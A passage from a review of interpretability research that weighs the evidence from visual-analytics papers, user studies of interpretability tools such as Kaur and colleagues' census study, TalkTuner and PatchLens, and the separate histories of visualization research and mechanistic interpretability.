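The same survey calls the advantages of these systems undeniable, because they help experts design networks, understand them and correct their failures. Its counts don't establish this. The survey excluded papers that focus on improving a network's performance, and more than a third of the papers it included had no participants whom a system could have helped. Its call for shared benchmarks, with well-defined data and tasks for comparing systems, is easier to defend.

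### How two reviewers read 52 papers

Subramonyam and Hullman checked whether the conclusions of VIS4ML papers follow from their evidence. They started with 414 papers, 259 from an earlier survey of work published between 2010 and 2020 and 155 from a keyword search covering 2020 to 2022. Subramonyam read the abstract and main contributions of each.

To qualify, a paper had to present an interactive visualization for analysing machine learning and explain how using it could change some part of a model or its training. It also had to state the design goals and include some kind of evaluation. This left 76 papers, from which the two researchers took a sample of 52 without explaining how they chose it. The sample includes ActiVis, LSTMVis, Seq2Seq-Vis, Summit, GAN Lab and NeuroCartography.

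Both researchers first read the same five papers and used them to decide what to record. They then divided the sample, one taking 27 papers and the other 25, and spent two to three hours on each paper. For every insight in a paper, they recorded what the user needed to know beforehand, which data and model the insight concerned, and what anyone did as a result. They discussed their findings every week, but each paper had only one coder in the final round, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed. The less clear-cut counts could be off by a few papers.

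### What the 52 papers reported

All 52 papers used some form of case study, with real experts or imaginary users. Other kinds of evidence were less common:

| Evidence | Papers |
|---|---|
| Case study or usage scenario | 52 |
| Users' opinions of the system | 34 |
| The researchers' own inspection of what a technique produced | 16 |
| Measured performance of an algorithm | 10 |
| Measured performance of users | 8 |
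| Comparison of the output with that of other techniques | 5 |

The eight papers that measured users' performance recorded, for example, how long people took, how many assigned tasks they got right, or how much the labels in a data set improved. Users' opinions are easier to collect, but the quiz in the *Transformer Explainer* study showed that they can be a poor guide to what people have learned.

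Subramonyam and Hullman also traced what happened after each insight. A paper might describe an expert who notices a fault, but the model improves only if someone then changes it. The 52 papers divide as follows:

| What followed from the insights | Papers |
|---|---|
| An expert took at least one action | 15 |
| Only the researchers took action, in case studies they had designed | 12 |
| Nobody took action, but the paper described a possible one | 15 |
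| No action, real or hypothetical | 10 |

The account of Carol's session with ActiVis, for example, ends with her decision to change the model's training.

Only 19 papers described or measured an action's effect on the modelling process, usually as a change in accuracy or error. In one of the better examples, an expert added batch normalization (which rescales activations during training), retrained the network and lowered its error by 9 per cent. This is stronger evidence that the change helped than that the visualization did, because an expert might well have tried such a common technique anyway.

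The counts would also be lower if they included only actions on models that people needed. Subramonyam and Hullman's examples of actions that someone actually took include changing the learning rate in GAN Lab, whose two-dimensional models have no practical use.

Many of the insights also depended on approximations. Sixteen papers used t-SNE or similar projections, and 12 used dimensionality reduction methods such as PCA or UMAP. Some researchers explained how they chose the settings for these methods, while others gave only the values or left them out, which makes it harder to judge whether a cluster on the screen is real.

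Two papers seemed to acknowledge the problem by avoiding such projections. One was LSTMVis, by Strobelt and colleagues, who had found the results harder to interpret when the display lost its connection to the data.

The papers often involved few people and described them poorly. In 40 of the 52 papers, the researchers consulted experts about what the system should do, but many didn't explain how they chose them. These early studies had between two and 20 participants, and in three papers the experts were the researchers themselves. Only five papers involved both machine learning experts and experts in the field where the model would be used.

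### What one success can prove

The audit's central criticism is that a successful case study shows only that a system can help someone at least once. Showing that it helps on average requires more cases and a baseline of what similar experts achieve without the system.

Suppose ten experts each spend an afternoon with a new system. Three find a change that raises their model's accuracy by two percentage points and seven find nothing, so the average gain is 0.6 points. Ten similar experts spend the afternoon with their usual tools, and five find a two-point improvement, so the average gain is 1 point. A paper about one of the three successful sessions would be truthful even though the system made the experts less productive.

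The risk grows when researchers can choose which session to report. If a session has a 10 per cent chance of producing a striking insight, a team that runs 30 sessions has a 96 per cent chance of getting at least one. Readers need to know whether the published example came from the first session or the thirtieth, but Subramonyam and Hullman found that papers generally omit this. They single out the LSTMVis paper as an exception because Strobelt and colleagues mentioned exploring many possible analyses before choosing their examples, but it is still unclear how many analyses they needed to find good ones.

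Researchers can also fit a system too closely to the examples they use to demonstrate it. They often choose data sets that the machine learning community knows thoroughly (nine of the papers used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 and six used MNIST), then present a known pattern as confirmation that the system works. This is a reasonable first check, but people who know what pattern they hope to see can adjust a display until the pattern appears. Subramonyam and Hullman saw a similar problem in several papers where the experts who had helped design a system also evaluated it. Such experts already know how to read the display, and the researchers have built it around the experts' habits.

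Some conclusions go beyond the model in the case study. A user can check whether removing certain training examples changes this model's accuracy on this data set, but needs other models and new data to check whether a whole class of models has the same blind spot. Subramonyam and Hullman found only a couple of papers that tested how robust their insights were, for example by trying other inputs or another architecture.

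### The case for exploratory design studies

Subramonyam and Hullman accept that using case studies is reasonable in a young field where researchers put great effort into building tools for work they may not know well. Many of the papers resemble design studies, which aren't experiments, and the two reviewers think it may be premature to expect their results to generalize.

Other arguments also support this defence. Researchers have to build a prototype before they can test it, and a controlled study of a poor one would waste the time of experts who are hard to recruit. Early sessions can reveal problems that a score would miss, as the engineers' complaints about the first two versions of ActiVis did. Vague questions may also have no correct answer to score responses against.

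The defence covers a design study's claims about its own users and their problem, but not the broader claims that Subramonyam and Hullman often found, such as that a system demonstrates the value of human knowledge in machine learning. Later papers then cite earlier exploratory projects, whose results nobody has tested, as proof that visual analytics has achieved "great success" in interpreting deep networks.

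Researchers can also work around the lack of known correct answers. They can plant a fault in a model, or choose a fault they already understand, and compare how many people find it with the system and with a plainer tool. Labarta and colleagues tested SemanticLens this way, but without a comparison group.

The audit's recommendations are mostly about reporting. Researchers should state which data sets they used, how large a model the system can handle, how long users needed to learn it and where they became confused. They should also give the model's performance before and after any change, the settings of methods like t-SNE, and the effort it took to find the published examples. Most of this would take little work, and reporting the effort spent finding examples would let readers judge how selective they are. Subramonyam and Hullman call their proposals tentative because they haven't tested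 whether such reforms work.

The audit covers only papers whose researchers said how their system could change a model, so its figures don't describe the whole field. Reading the papers also can't show what happened afterwards, such as the deployment of ActiVis. And a system can be useful without improving a model. Someone who uses Summit may want to know how a network represents a tench, and a correct answer would be worth having. But a claim to have understood a network needs evidence too. On that question, La Rosa and colleagues' finding that only ten of 67 systems let users change a model's internals is more informative than the number of papers that reported higher accuracy.

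### The 2026 survey and its claim of "unequivocal evidence"

*Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics* (Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues, July 2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion. According to its abstract, it surveys more than 200 papers and provides "unequivocal evidence" of the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. It doesn't cite Subramonyam and Hullman's audit.

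One survey covered 184 papers. It started with 198 papers from relevant sessions of IEEE VIS between 2016 and 2025 and added 57 more chosen by title. It then excluded papers that weren't about helping people work on machine learning, along with surveys and empirical studies that didn't involve a concrete system.

Six coders classified the papers in 24 categories covering the model, the visualization, the interaction and the resulting actions. They practised on ten papers, and pairs of coders then independently classified 41, agreeing 94 per cent of the time. Their coding is better documented than the 2023 audit's.

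The category closest to evidence of benefit is whether a paper reports that users acted on what they had learned:

| Reported action | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Action within the visual analytics system | 111 | 60.3% |
| Action outside it, such as writing code | 23 | 12.5% |
| Action only envisioned | 22 | 12.0% |
| No action | 28 | 15.2% |

The actions include changing training settings, choosing different input features, selecting or editing data, correcting labels and rewriting prompts. Xing and colleagues also found that systems increasingly let users act without leaving the display, and about 65 per cent of those in papers from 2022 onwards did so. They attribute the growth to built-in tools for steering models, correcting labels and editing prompts.

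The 24 categories are useful for describing what people can do with the systems, but none records whether the action improved the model, by how much, what the researchers compared it with, or what kind of evaluation they carried out. For example, lowering the learning rate counts as an action even if the model then gets worse.

The first two rows add up to 134 papers with a reported action, or 73 per cent. Subramonyam and Hullman found that 27 of 52 papers, or 52 per cent, reported an action someone had actually taken, even though they had selected papers that explained how a system could change a model. Part of the difference may be real progress, since the newer survey includes three more years. But the surveys also define actions differently. The 2026 survey counts editing a prompt, for example, and its coders found no examples of that before 2022. The two percentages therefore can't show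 how much the field has improved.

### The argument from information theory

Xing and colleagues make their strongest claim as part of a theoretical argument. They treat building a model as a search through an enormous set of possible models. Each decision by the developer, such as choosing a neural network over a decision tree, narrows the set. To decide well, the developer needs data about the current model. Reading all the raw data would take too long, and a single score such as accuracy leaves out too much. A visualization keeps more information than the score and, they argue, takes about as little effort to read.

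For example, suppose a model's errors have eight possible causes, all equally likely. Identifying the right one takes three bits of information, since 2³ = 8. An accuracy of 80 per cent doesn't rule out any of them. A chart showing that nearly all the errors are in one category might rule out six, which would provide two of the three bits in a few seconds of reading.

This account plausibly explains how a visualization could help, but it doesn't show that the 184 systems did. The theory also allows for a chart that misleads the developer into ruling out the true cause, in which case the two remaining causes are both wrong and the search takes longer. Whether a system is worth using therefore depends on how much it narrows the search, how often it misleads, and how much time it takes. Xing and colleagues mention earlier work that estimated how much human knowledge went into two machine learning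 projects, but they made no such estimates for the systems in their survey. They report instead that 28 per cent of the papers involved changes to training settings and 9 per cent changes to the architecture, which shows only that people intervened.

### Why a survey of published successes can't settle the matter

Even with a category for improvement, the survey's sources would have been skewed toward successful systems. Researchers choose their best examples, and papers with good examples are presumably more likely to pass peer review, so a survey of IEEE VIS papers will seldom include a system that helped nobody.

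If 1,000 teams each built a very useful system and tried it on a real problem, 800 might have a success to report. If the systems were useless, perhaps 200 still would, because experts often find faults in their models by other means and some changes improve a model by luck. Either number could fill a conference with room for 184 papers. The surveyed papers would look much the same in both cases, so we can't use them to determine whether the systems are very useful or useless.

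Surveying 184 papers of the same kind instead of 52 gives a more precise picture of what researchers publish, but it still leaves out the failures they don't publish. To distinguish the two cases, researchers could compare the tools with a plainer one, keep records of every session, successful or not, and do follow-up studies of systems after release.

The 2026 survey establishes that researchers have built many systems through which people can influence machine learning, and that most of the papers describe someone doing so. It also found that support for data preparation and training is thin. Of the 118 papers about developing models, 95 display results from the evaluation stage, compared with 33 that display data preparation and 27 that display training. Xing and colleagues argue that many failures originate in the data, so tools that concentrate on evaluation may reveal symptoms more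 often than causes.

Their list of open problems is more cautious than their abstract. They ask how to tell whether a system that only explains a model leads to better models, when the user may act hours or days afterwards and in other software. They also ask whether understanding without action is sometimes the right goal, as when a regulator audits a model that someone else built.

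## What studies with practitioners and other users found

Xing and colleagues asked whether understanding a model is sometimes enough, even if nobody acts on that understanding. Few papers about systems test what users understood, so settling this requires studies of people that separate three outcomes. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist a display of the internals of a model that detects pneumonia. She *likes the tool* if she would choose to use it again. She *understands the model* better if the display helps her predict what the model will do with a new X-ray. She *makes better decisions* if she more often accepts the model's correct answers and rejects its wrong ones.

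Liking a system, predicting its model's output and performing a task well are separate outcomes, and one doesn't guarantee another. The radiologist may like a display that misleads her, or correctly predict that the model will call an X-ray healthy without knowing whether the patient is healthy. In *Gamut*, a study of a visual analytics system by Fred Hohman of the Summit team and others, data scientists asked if they could use the system in their own work, which suggests that they liked it. *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reports on task performance, finding that interpretability can more than double the productivity of audits.

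### Who wants an interpretation, and why

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 people, mostly data scientists and machine learning engineers, at 20 companies in fields such as banking, healthcare and transport. The interviews averaged 52 minutes and covered when and why interpretability mattered in the participants' work, and who else it involved.

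The interviewees described three roles. *Builders* develop the model. *Breakers*, such as doctors, product managers and legal auditors, look for faults using knowledge that the builders lack. *Consumers* use the model's output, often inside the same company. One person can have several roles. The reasons for interpreting a model were to find and fix faults, to support decisions or learn about the subject, and to gain trust. One interviewee had built a model of why customers return to a service and cared more about understanding those reasons than about accurate predictions.

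Much of the trust that mattered was between colleagues. An interviewee from banking said that explanations had gradually won over the company's legal and compliance staff, who then gave his team more freedom in choosing models. But a poor explanation can persuade colleagues too. Some interviewees suggested that including an explanation reassured people, whatever it contained.

Most of the systems described so far assume one person studying one model, but the interviewees spent much of their time comparing successive versions of a model and explaining models to people without technical training. They had no established method for comparing versions. Some faults were in the software that supplied the model's data, where a display of neurons would be of little help.

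Hong and colleagues recruited their interviewees through acquaintances and referrals, and invited people who had experience with interpretability or with explaining models to others. The sample therefore can't show how common these needs are. Interviews also record what people say about their work, which may differ from what they do.

### Reading the plots of a faulty model

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, interviewed six data scientists about common problems, then planted those problems in a data set and watched 11 others at a large technology company work with it. The data came from the 1994 US census, and a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

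Each participant used one of two tools. A generalized additive model (GAM) adds up a separate contribution from each input feature, so a person can plot each contribution as a curve:

score = f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(hours worked) + …

The other tool, SHAP, takes a trained model, which may be too complex to plot this way, and divides the credit for each prediction among the input features.

One planted fault imitated careless handling of missing values. For 10 per cent of the high earners, the researchers replaced the real age with 38, the average in the data. Suppose the data originally contained 10,000 high earners and 1,000 people aged 38, of whom 300 were high earners. Moving another 1,000 high earners to age 38 raises the share of high earners at that age from 30 to 65 per cent. The model learns this, so the plot for age has a spike at 38.

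| Planted problem | Noticed by (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Missing ages replaced with the average | 4 |
| Data from 1994 used for predictions today | 10 |
| One type of employer entered under three names | 1 |
| Two features containing the same information | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary ranges | 3 |
| Too few examples to work out how to improve the model | 8 |

The researchers asked a question about each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion in the answer. Participants still noticed only about 2.5 of the six problems on average, while rating their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant admitted to not knowing the reason for the spike at 38 but concluded that it "makes sense".

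A survey of 197 data scientists used the same data and tools. For some plots, at least half the participants couldn't say even roughly what the scores represented. No more than 5.6 per cent described the scores accurately for any type of plot. About two-thirds still rated the model ready for deployment. GAM users read the plots more accurately than SHAP users, but the tools explained different models, so the comparison isn't only between displays.

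Kaur and colleagues also gave about half the participants plots that showed the least important features as the most important and vice versa. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they had paid some attention to what the plots showed. But they were no more likely to express suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. People with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

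This is good evidence that participants misread the plots, but weaker evidence that the plots caused excess trust, because no group judged the model without them. The model was right about 90 per cent of the time, and some participants said they would deploy it because of its performance figures or their own intuition. Others cited the plots as a reason for confidence. The study used tables of familiar features such as age and education. A t-SNE plot of activations is probably even easier to misread, because its axes have no such meaning.

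### Predicting what activates a unit

The pictures in Summit, called feature visualizations, are supposed to show what each channel of InceptionV1 responds to. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether such pictures help people make correct predictions about the same network. If a picture shows that a channel responds to dogs' eyes, a person should be able to predict that covering the eyes in a photograph will reduce the channel's activation more than covering the tail.

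The researchers took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each, with a square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants saw nine reference images for the channel and chose the copy that they thought would activate it more. Altogether, 323 crowdworkers took part, and the main comparison had 50 for each type of reference image:

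| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Feature visualizations | 67–68% |
| Photographs, photographs blurred except for one patch, or a mixture of photographs and feature visualizations | 66–67% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent, and always choosing the copy that left the main object visible would score 63 per cent. People without reference images did better than guessing, probably because some parts of a photograph are obviously more important than others. Feature visualizations improved scores by only seven or eight percentage points, about as much as ordinary photographs did. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

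*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, asked people which of two different photographs would activate a unit more. Participants did better with photographs as references than with feature visualizations. These experiments suggest that Summit's users should rely on its image patches at least as much as on its synthetic pictures.

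The test changes the input by covering part of a photograph, so it measures whether people know what activates a channel, not whether they know how the channel affects the network's answer. Large squares also can't separate causes that are close together, such as an eye and the fur around it.

### Whether larger vision models are easier to read

If superposition is what makes single neurons confusing, larger models might be easier to understand because they have more neurons and could give each concept its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this on nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. The training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images.

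More than 1,900 crowdworkers answered questions about 767 units. For each question, they saw the images that activated a unit most and least, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more strongly. The researchers kept about 76,000 of more than 130,000 responses after checking for inattention and repeat participation.

With photographs as references, people were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and most of the differences between models weren't statistically significant. Larger models and larger training sets didn't make units easier to interpret. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. Feature visualizations were again less helpful than photographs.

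The 80 per cent figure comes from an easy test, in which the two new photographs were the most and least activating in the whole data set. The researchers repeated the experiment on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of each unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and with feature visualizations it was close to chance. People had learned to recognize what activates a unit most, but couldn't extend this to weaker activations. A list of top examples, which many of the systems described earlier show, may therefore make users think they understand a unit better than they do. Showing texts that activate a feature at various strengths, as DECODE does, is a sensible precaution.

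These results apply to single units of vision models that were small by today's standards. They don't show whether people can predict the behaviour of SAE features or circuits. Zimmermann and colleagues say they measured only one form of mechanistic interpretability.

Such experiments are also expensive. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. The researchers released their data so that others could develop automatic measures to use instead. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes such measures, including one for how easily people can see what a unit's example images have in common, and checks several against human judgments. A measure that matches human judgments of clarity can save money, but it still doesn't test whether the clear units help anyone understand the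 model.

### Showing chatbot users the model's picture of them

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents TalkTuner, a mechanistic interpretability tool for the general public that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The team included Martin Wattenberg, who had also worked on GAN Lab.

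The team trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, on the chatbot LLaMa2Chat-13B. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ · x))

With activations x = (2, 1) and weights θ = (1.5, −1), the total is 2 and the probability is about 0.88. The real probes use 5,120 activations. The team had no suitable conversations with labelled users, so it used language models to write 13,900 conversations in which the user had a given attribute. The best probes classified 94 to 98 per cent of the held-out conversations correctly.

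Users can also change an attribute, and the software then adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, much as ConceptViz does with SAE features. The researchers trained separate probes for this because directions that were slightly worse for reading an attribute were better for changing it. In a test with 30 questions for each attribute, GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their settings for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions.

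Nineteen people then used the chatbot to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used it once without the dashboard, once with it, and once with both the dashboard and its controls. All had used chatbots before, and 16 were students or researchers. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right about age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. Over all turns, it was right more often for men (70 per cent) than for women (59 per cent).

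Participants wanted to see what the chatbot had inferred about them (rated 6.1 on a 7-point scale) and to use the controls (6.0). But five said seeing these inferences was uncomfortable, and seven worried about privacy.

The study also found some evidence of understanding. Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers, including some biases the researchers hadn't expected. When one participant who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three found that they got more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. One man learned that the chatbot had wrongly classified him as a woman, which explained why it kept suggesting dresses.

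These discoveries came from interventions, so they are better evidence than a correlation between the dashboard and the answers. But each participant saw only a few regenerated answers, and the low-status direction may also change other things. Chen and colleagues acknowledge assuming that the attributes were independent inside the model. Repeating the trip request many times, with the status stated in words as well as set by the control, would show whether the shorter trip was a stable bias or a side effect of steering.

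The effect on trust was mixed. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether it had inferred their attributes correctly, and some trusted it less after finding stereotypes. It is reasonable to lose trust after finding a bias, but riskier to gain it because the chatbot guessed one's age, since it could still recommend a bad exercise plan. The study didn't measure whether participants ended up with better plans or could predict how a new setting would change an answer.

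### What thirteen novices could not conclude

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, studied whether people without a background in machine learning can use two research techniques. The *logit lens* reads a model's intermediate states as words. It takes the matrix W that turns the model's final state into scores for the next token and applies it to the state *x* at an earlier layer ℓ:

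scores at layer ℓ = W · x(ℓ)

The highest-scoring tokens suggest what information the state contains, but later layers may overwrite that information. *Activation patching* tests whether the model uses it by copying a state from one run of the model into another. In the paper's example, the model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". The researchers took a state from the middle of the network at the word "Tower" in a similar sentence about the Eiffel Tower. When they copied it into the Colosseum run, the answer changed to "Paris".

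One team ran a workshop on the logit lens for 13 philosophy graduate students before designing its tool. The students followed a programming notebook and then explored their own questions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Of the ten who finished, nine found something potentially interesting. One wanted to know whether gender stereotypes appear inside the model and wrote the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". In several intermediate layers, "steward" ranked highly, but the model's final answer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

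The student was rightly unsure how to draw firm conclusions about the model in general from this. "Steward" might reflect a stereotype about women's jobs, or only the fact that pilots and stewards both work on planes. To decide between these explanations, the student would need to test many occupations, compare prompts without the gendered pairs, and intervene on the intermediate state to see whether it affects the answer. Several students asked for a way to intervene. They could write single prompts fairly easily but struggled to turn them into experiments, and one produced too many graphs to read.

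After the workshop, some students felt more confident about explaining how language models produce text, and others felt less confident. Those who lost confidence had been the most confident at the start. Lincroft and colleagues regard the loss of confidence as a healthy correction, which is plausible, but the workshop had no knowledge test that could distinguish a correction from confusion.

### PatchLens compared with a simpler explanation

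PatchLens runs both techniques in a web browser. It shows a grid with a row for each input token and a column for each layer, and each cell contains the token that its state most resembles. To patch a state, the user drags a cell from one prompt's grid to another's. Ten more philosophy students tried the first version, and the nine who rated its usability gave it an average of 52 out of 100, well below the usual benchmark of 68.

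After revising the tool, the researchers recruited people online who had no formal background in AI and randomly assigned them to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, the teaching tool that did well in Cho and colleagues' quiz. The final sample had 61 people:

| Measure | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average correct answers, out of 13 | 7.4 | 8.7 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
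| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

The quiz result was inconclusive. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.8 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.3 more, so a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely but a substantial disadvantage is possible. The Transformer Explainer users were also more interested in AI at the start. One question depended on the word "weights", which only Transformer Explainer had taught, and leaving that question out reduced the difference by a quarter.

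The researchers limited the quiz to facts that either tool could teach, such as that a model produces text one token at a time. This made the comparison fairer but left out what is distinctive about PatchLens, because nobody had to interpret a new patching result or say what it did not prove. Testing that skill would have come closer to measuring what the philosophy students lacked.

PatchLens users experimented more than the other group. Many adapted a question from the tutorial, for example replacing a favourite colour with a favourite pet to test whether the model remembers earlier conversations. They also complained more about the interface and less about jargon. But their self-ratings were higher than their quiz accuracy on six of nine topics, compared with one of nine for the other group. Still, in both groups, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher.

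The quiz came right after a single session, and the study didn't examine how people used chatbots later. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on whether such lessons improve decisions. In an experiment by Puppart and Aru, a short explanation of how a model works and where it fails didn't stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and it made them ignore more of the correct ones. Clerc and colleagues found that a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's answers. The workshop may have worked better because it was longer, or because it also taught students how to question answers.

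### How interpretability researchers work

Far less evidence exists about people who use mechanistic tools professionally. Davis (2025), in *Visualizing Interpretability*, surveyed machine learning researchers about their tools and reported that they valued analyzing activation patterns. The only published chart of responses shows two answers. Davis also interviewed one researcher, Shivam Raval, a co-author of the TalkTuner paper, who considered interactive visualization important for forming and checking hypotheses but worried that colleagues might be reluctant to try new tools.

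Davis concluded from two survey responses and an interview that existing tools are poorly integrated, and designed a prototype that combines several displays. This evidence can't show how widespread the problem is, or whether a new display would solve it. The complaint may still be justified. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) also note in *MURANO* that researchers may have to adapt the output of one software library for use in another, and they offer a framework that connects the steps. They demonstrate it by reproducing two established studies and working through an example with a sparse autoencoder. These demonstrations are a good test of the software, but they don't test whether researchers using it make fewer mistakes.

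A search found no other studies since 2025 of how interpretability researchers work, though it may have missed some. The sessions with DECODE's three experts come closest, but they tested only one system on one task. Interviews with about 20 researchers, modeled on Hong and colleagues' study, would be a modest project. Observing those researchers at work, with an approach like Kaur and colleagues', could also show whether they misread their own plots.

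## Why the two traditions developed largely apart

Sharkey and colleagues' 2025 review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability covers much of the same ground as visual analytics but cites nothing from that field's main conference. For example, they mention that image models sometimes identify a fish by the fingers of the person holding it, and credit the finding to a machine learning paper by Brendel and Bethge (2019). The Summit team inferred the same thing from the attribution graph for the tench, but the credit is fair because Brendel and Bethge's paper came out slightly earlier.

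### What each field cites

The review's reference list has several hundred entries. Some of them, sorted by where they appeared or who wrote them, are:

| Kind of source | Works cited |
|---|---|
| Papers from IEEE VIS or TVCG | 0 |
| Articles in *Distill* | 9 |
| Posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites popular with AI safety researchers | More than 30 |
| Papers from other venues co-written by a member of the LSTMVis team | 4 |

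The list rules out several easy explanations for the zero. Sharkey and colleagues cite dozens of forum posts, so they don't insist on formal publication. They also include superseded work, citing 14 works on single neurons and filters, going back to 2009, although they now consider single neurons a poor unit of explanation. They don't ignore interactive tools either, since they cite LM-Debugger, which lets users inspect and change what happens inside a transformer and which its developers presented at a language processing conference.

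The omission matters most in the review's discussion of how people interact with a model's internals. Sharkey and colleagues argue that researchers, auditors and ordinary users would benefit from being able to see and adjust what a network represents. Their open questions include how to visualize model internals intuitively, how to balance simplicity and depth in an interface, and what interfaces would make audits more thorough. Visualization researchers had been working on the first two questions for about nine years by then. The discussion cites only four works, three of which have Martin Wattenberg or Shan Carter as an author.

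Barez and colleagues' November 2026 review includes a longer history that goes back to a 1969 analysis of what simple networks can compute. It also covers a 1991 study in which Jeffrey Elman used principal component analysis to track a recurrent network's hidden states through a sentence. The LSTMVis team used the same technique to separate noun phrases from verb phrases, but the history doesn't mention that team. It names language processing and computer vision as communities where early work on network internals arose, and describes how scattered groups later came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Visualization research isn't among the groups it names.

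The review's alphabetical reference list contains no IEEE VIS paper between its first entry and "Grattafiori". This is weak evidence by itself, because Hohman, Kahng and Strobelt, three of the most likely first authors, would come later in the list.

Two reviews are a small sample, and people can know about work they don't cite. Sharkey and colleagues were also writing about the future of their field, so they had less reason to cover older tools. But *Circuit Tracing* fits the pattern, as its text never mentions Summit or visual analytics.

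Some visual analytics systems depend on work from mechanistic interpretability. ConceptViz displays SAEs from Google DeepMind with explanations from Neuronpedia, and DECODE's three scores come from a paper on automated interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues could not have drawn on ConceptViz, because their review came out ten months before it, and DECODE appeared in the same month as the review by Barez and colleagues. It is therefore too early to tell whether mechanistic interpretability researchers will take up the new systems, though they had years to notice the older ActiVis, LSTMVis and Summit.

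### The people and places in between

Both fields drew on articles in *Distill*. Barez and colleagues credit its articles on feature visualization and circuits with laying the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability. The Summit team built on some of the same articles and used feature visualizations throughout its graphs.

Shan Carter co-wrote seven of the nine *Distill* articles that Sharkey and colleagues cite, including one with Michael Nielsen about interfaces that use AI to extend human thinking. Carter later co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*. Wattenberg connects the fields even more directly, having worked on *Toy Models of Superposition*, the TalkTuner dashboard, and GAN Lab, which appeared at IEEE VIS. Wattenberg also co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues, which has 29 authors, so a team-wide lack of familiarity with IEEE VIS can't explain why the conference's papers are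 missing from it.

The LSTMVis team also links the two traditions. Sharkey and colleagues cite four papers by its members, but not LSTMVis itself. Hendrik Strobelt co-wrote one about what single units do in vision networks. Hanspeter Pfister co-wrote two in which researchers changed a model's internal representations to alter its output. Sebastian Gehrmann co-wrote the fourth, a 2020 study of gender bias in language models, with Vig and others.

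That study used *causal mediation analysis*, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular component. Suppose that after "The nurse said that", a model assigns "she" three times the probability of "he". The researchers run the model on "The man said that" and record the activation of one neuron. They then rerun the original sentence with that neuron fixed at the recorded value. If "she" is now only twice as likely as "he", the neuron carries part of the effect of the word "nurse".

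LSTMVis users needed a test like this because they could find hidden dimensions that matched a phrase but couldn't change them. Four years later, one of the tool's creators helped apply such a test to language models, and the results appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The knowledge evidently moved between fields through this researcher, and the citations alone would not reveal a connection between the two projects.

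The visualization community also has a meeting place for the two traditions in VISxAI, a workshop on visualization for explaining AI that IEEE VIS has hosted since 2018. The workshop invites interactive articles similar to those in *Distill*. Its influence on mechanistic interpretability is unclear.

### How language researchers were passed over

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe how the newer field overlooked another group besides visualization researchers: those who published work on language models at natural language processing conferences. By 2016, the year of LSTMVis, these researchers were publishing focused analyses of what networks learn about grammar. They had a popular workshop by 2018, and their main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

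Mechanistic interpretability began separately, in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the name, which first appeared publicly in 2020 in the *Distill* series on circuits. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, Olah wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most influenced a prediction. Saliency maps were then the dominant method for explaining image classifiers, but researchers were becoming sceptical of them. Much of the machine learning community then treated language as a side application. Saphra had found that, at a leading machine learning conference in 2020, papers citing the main computer vision conference outnumbered those citing any of the language conferences by more than three to one.

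In 2021, the circuits researchers switched from vision to language. Saphra and Wiegreffe call it a historical accident that these newcomers didn't engage with the people already pursuing similar goals. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their account of the language model literature in 2021 or 2022, so many new researchers never encountered the earlier work.

Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers often reinvented methods and repeated old debates. For example, researchers had known since 2013 that they could do a kind of arithmetic with the vectors that represent words:

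king − man + woman ≈ queen

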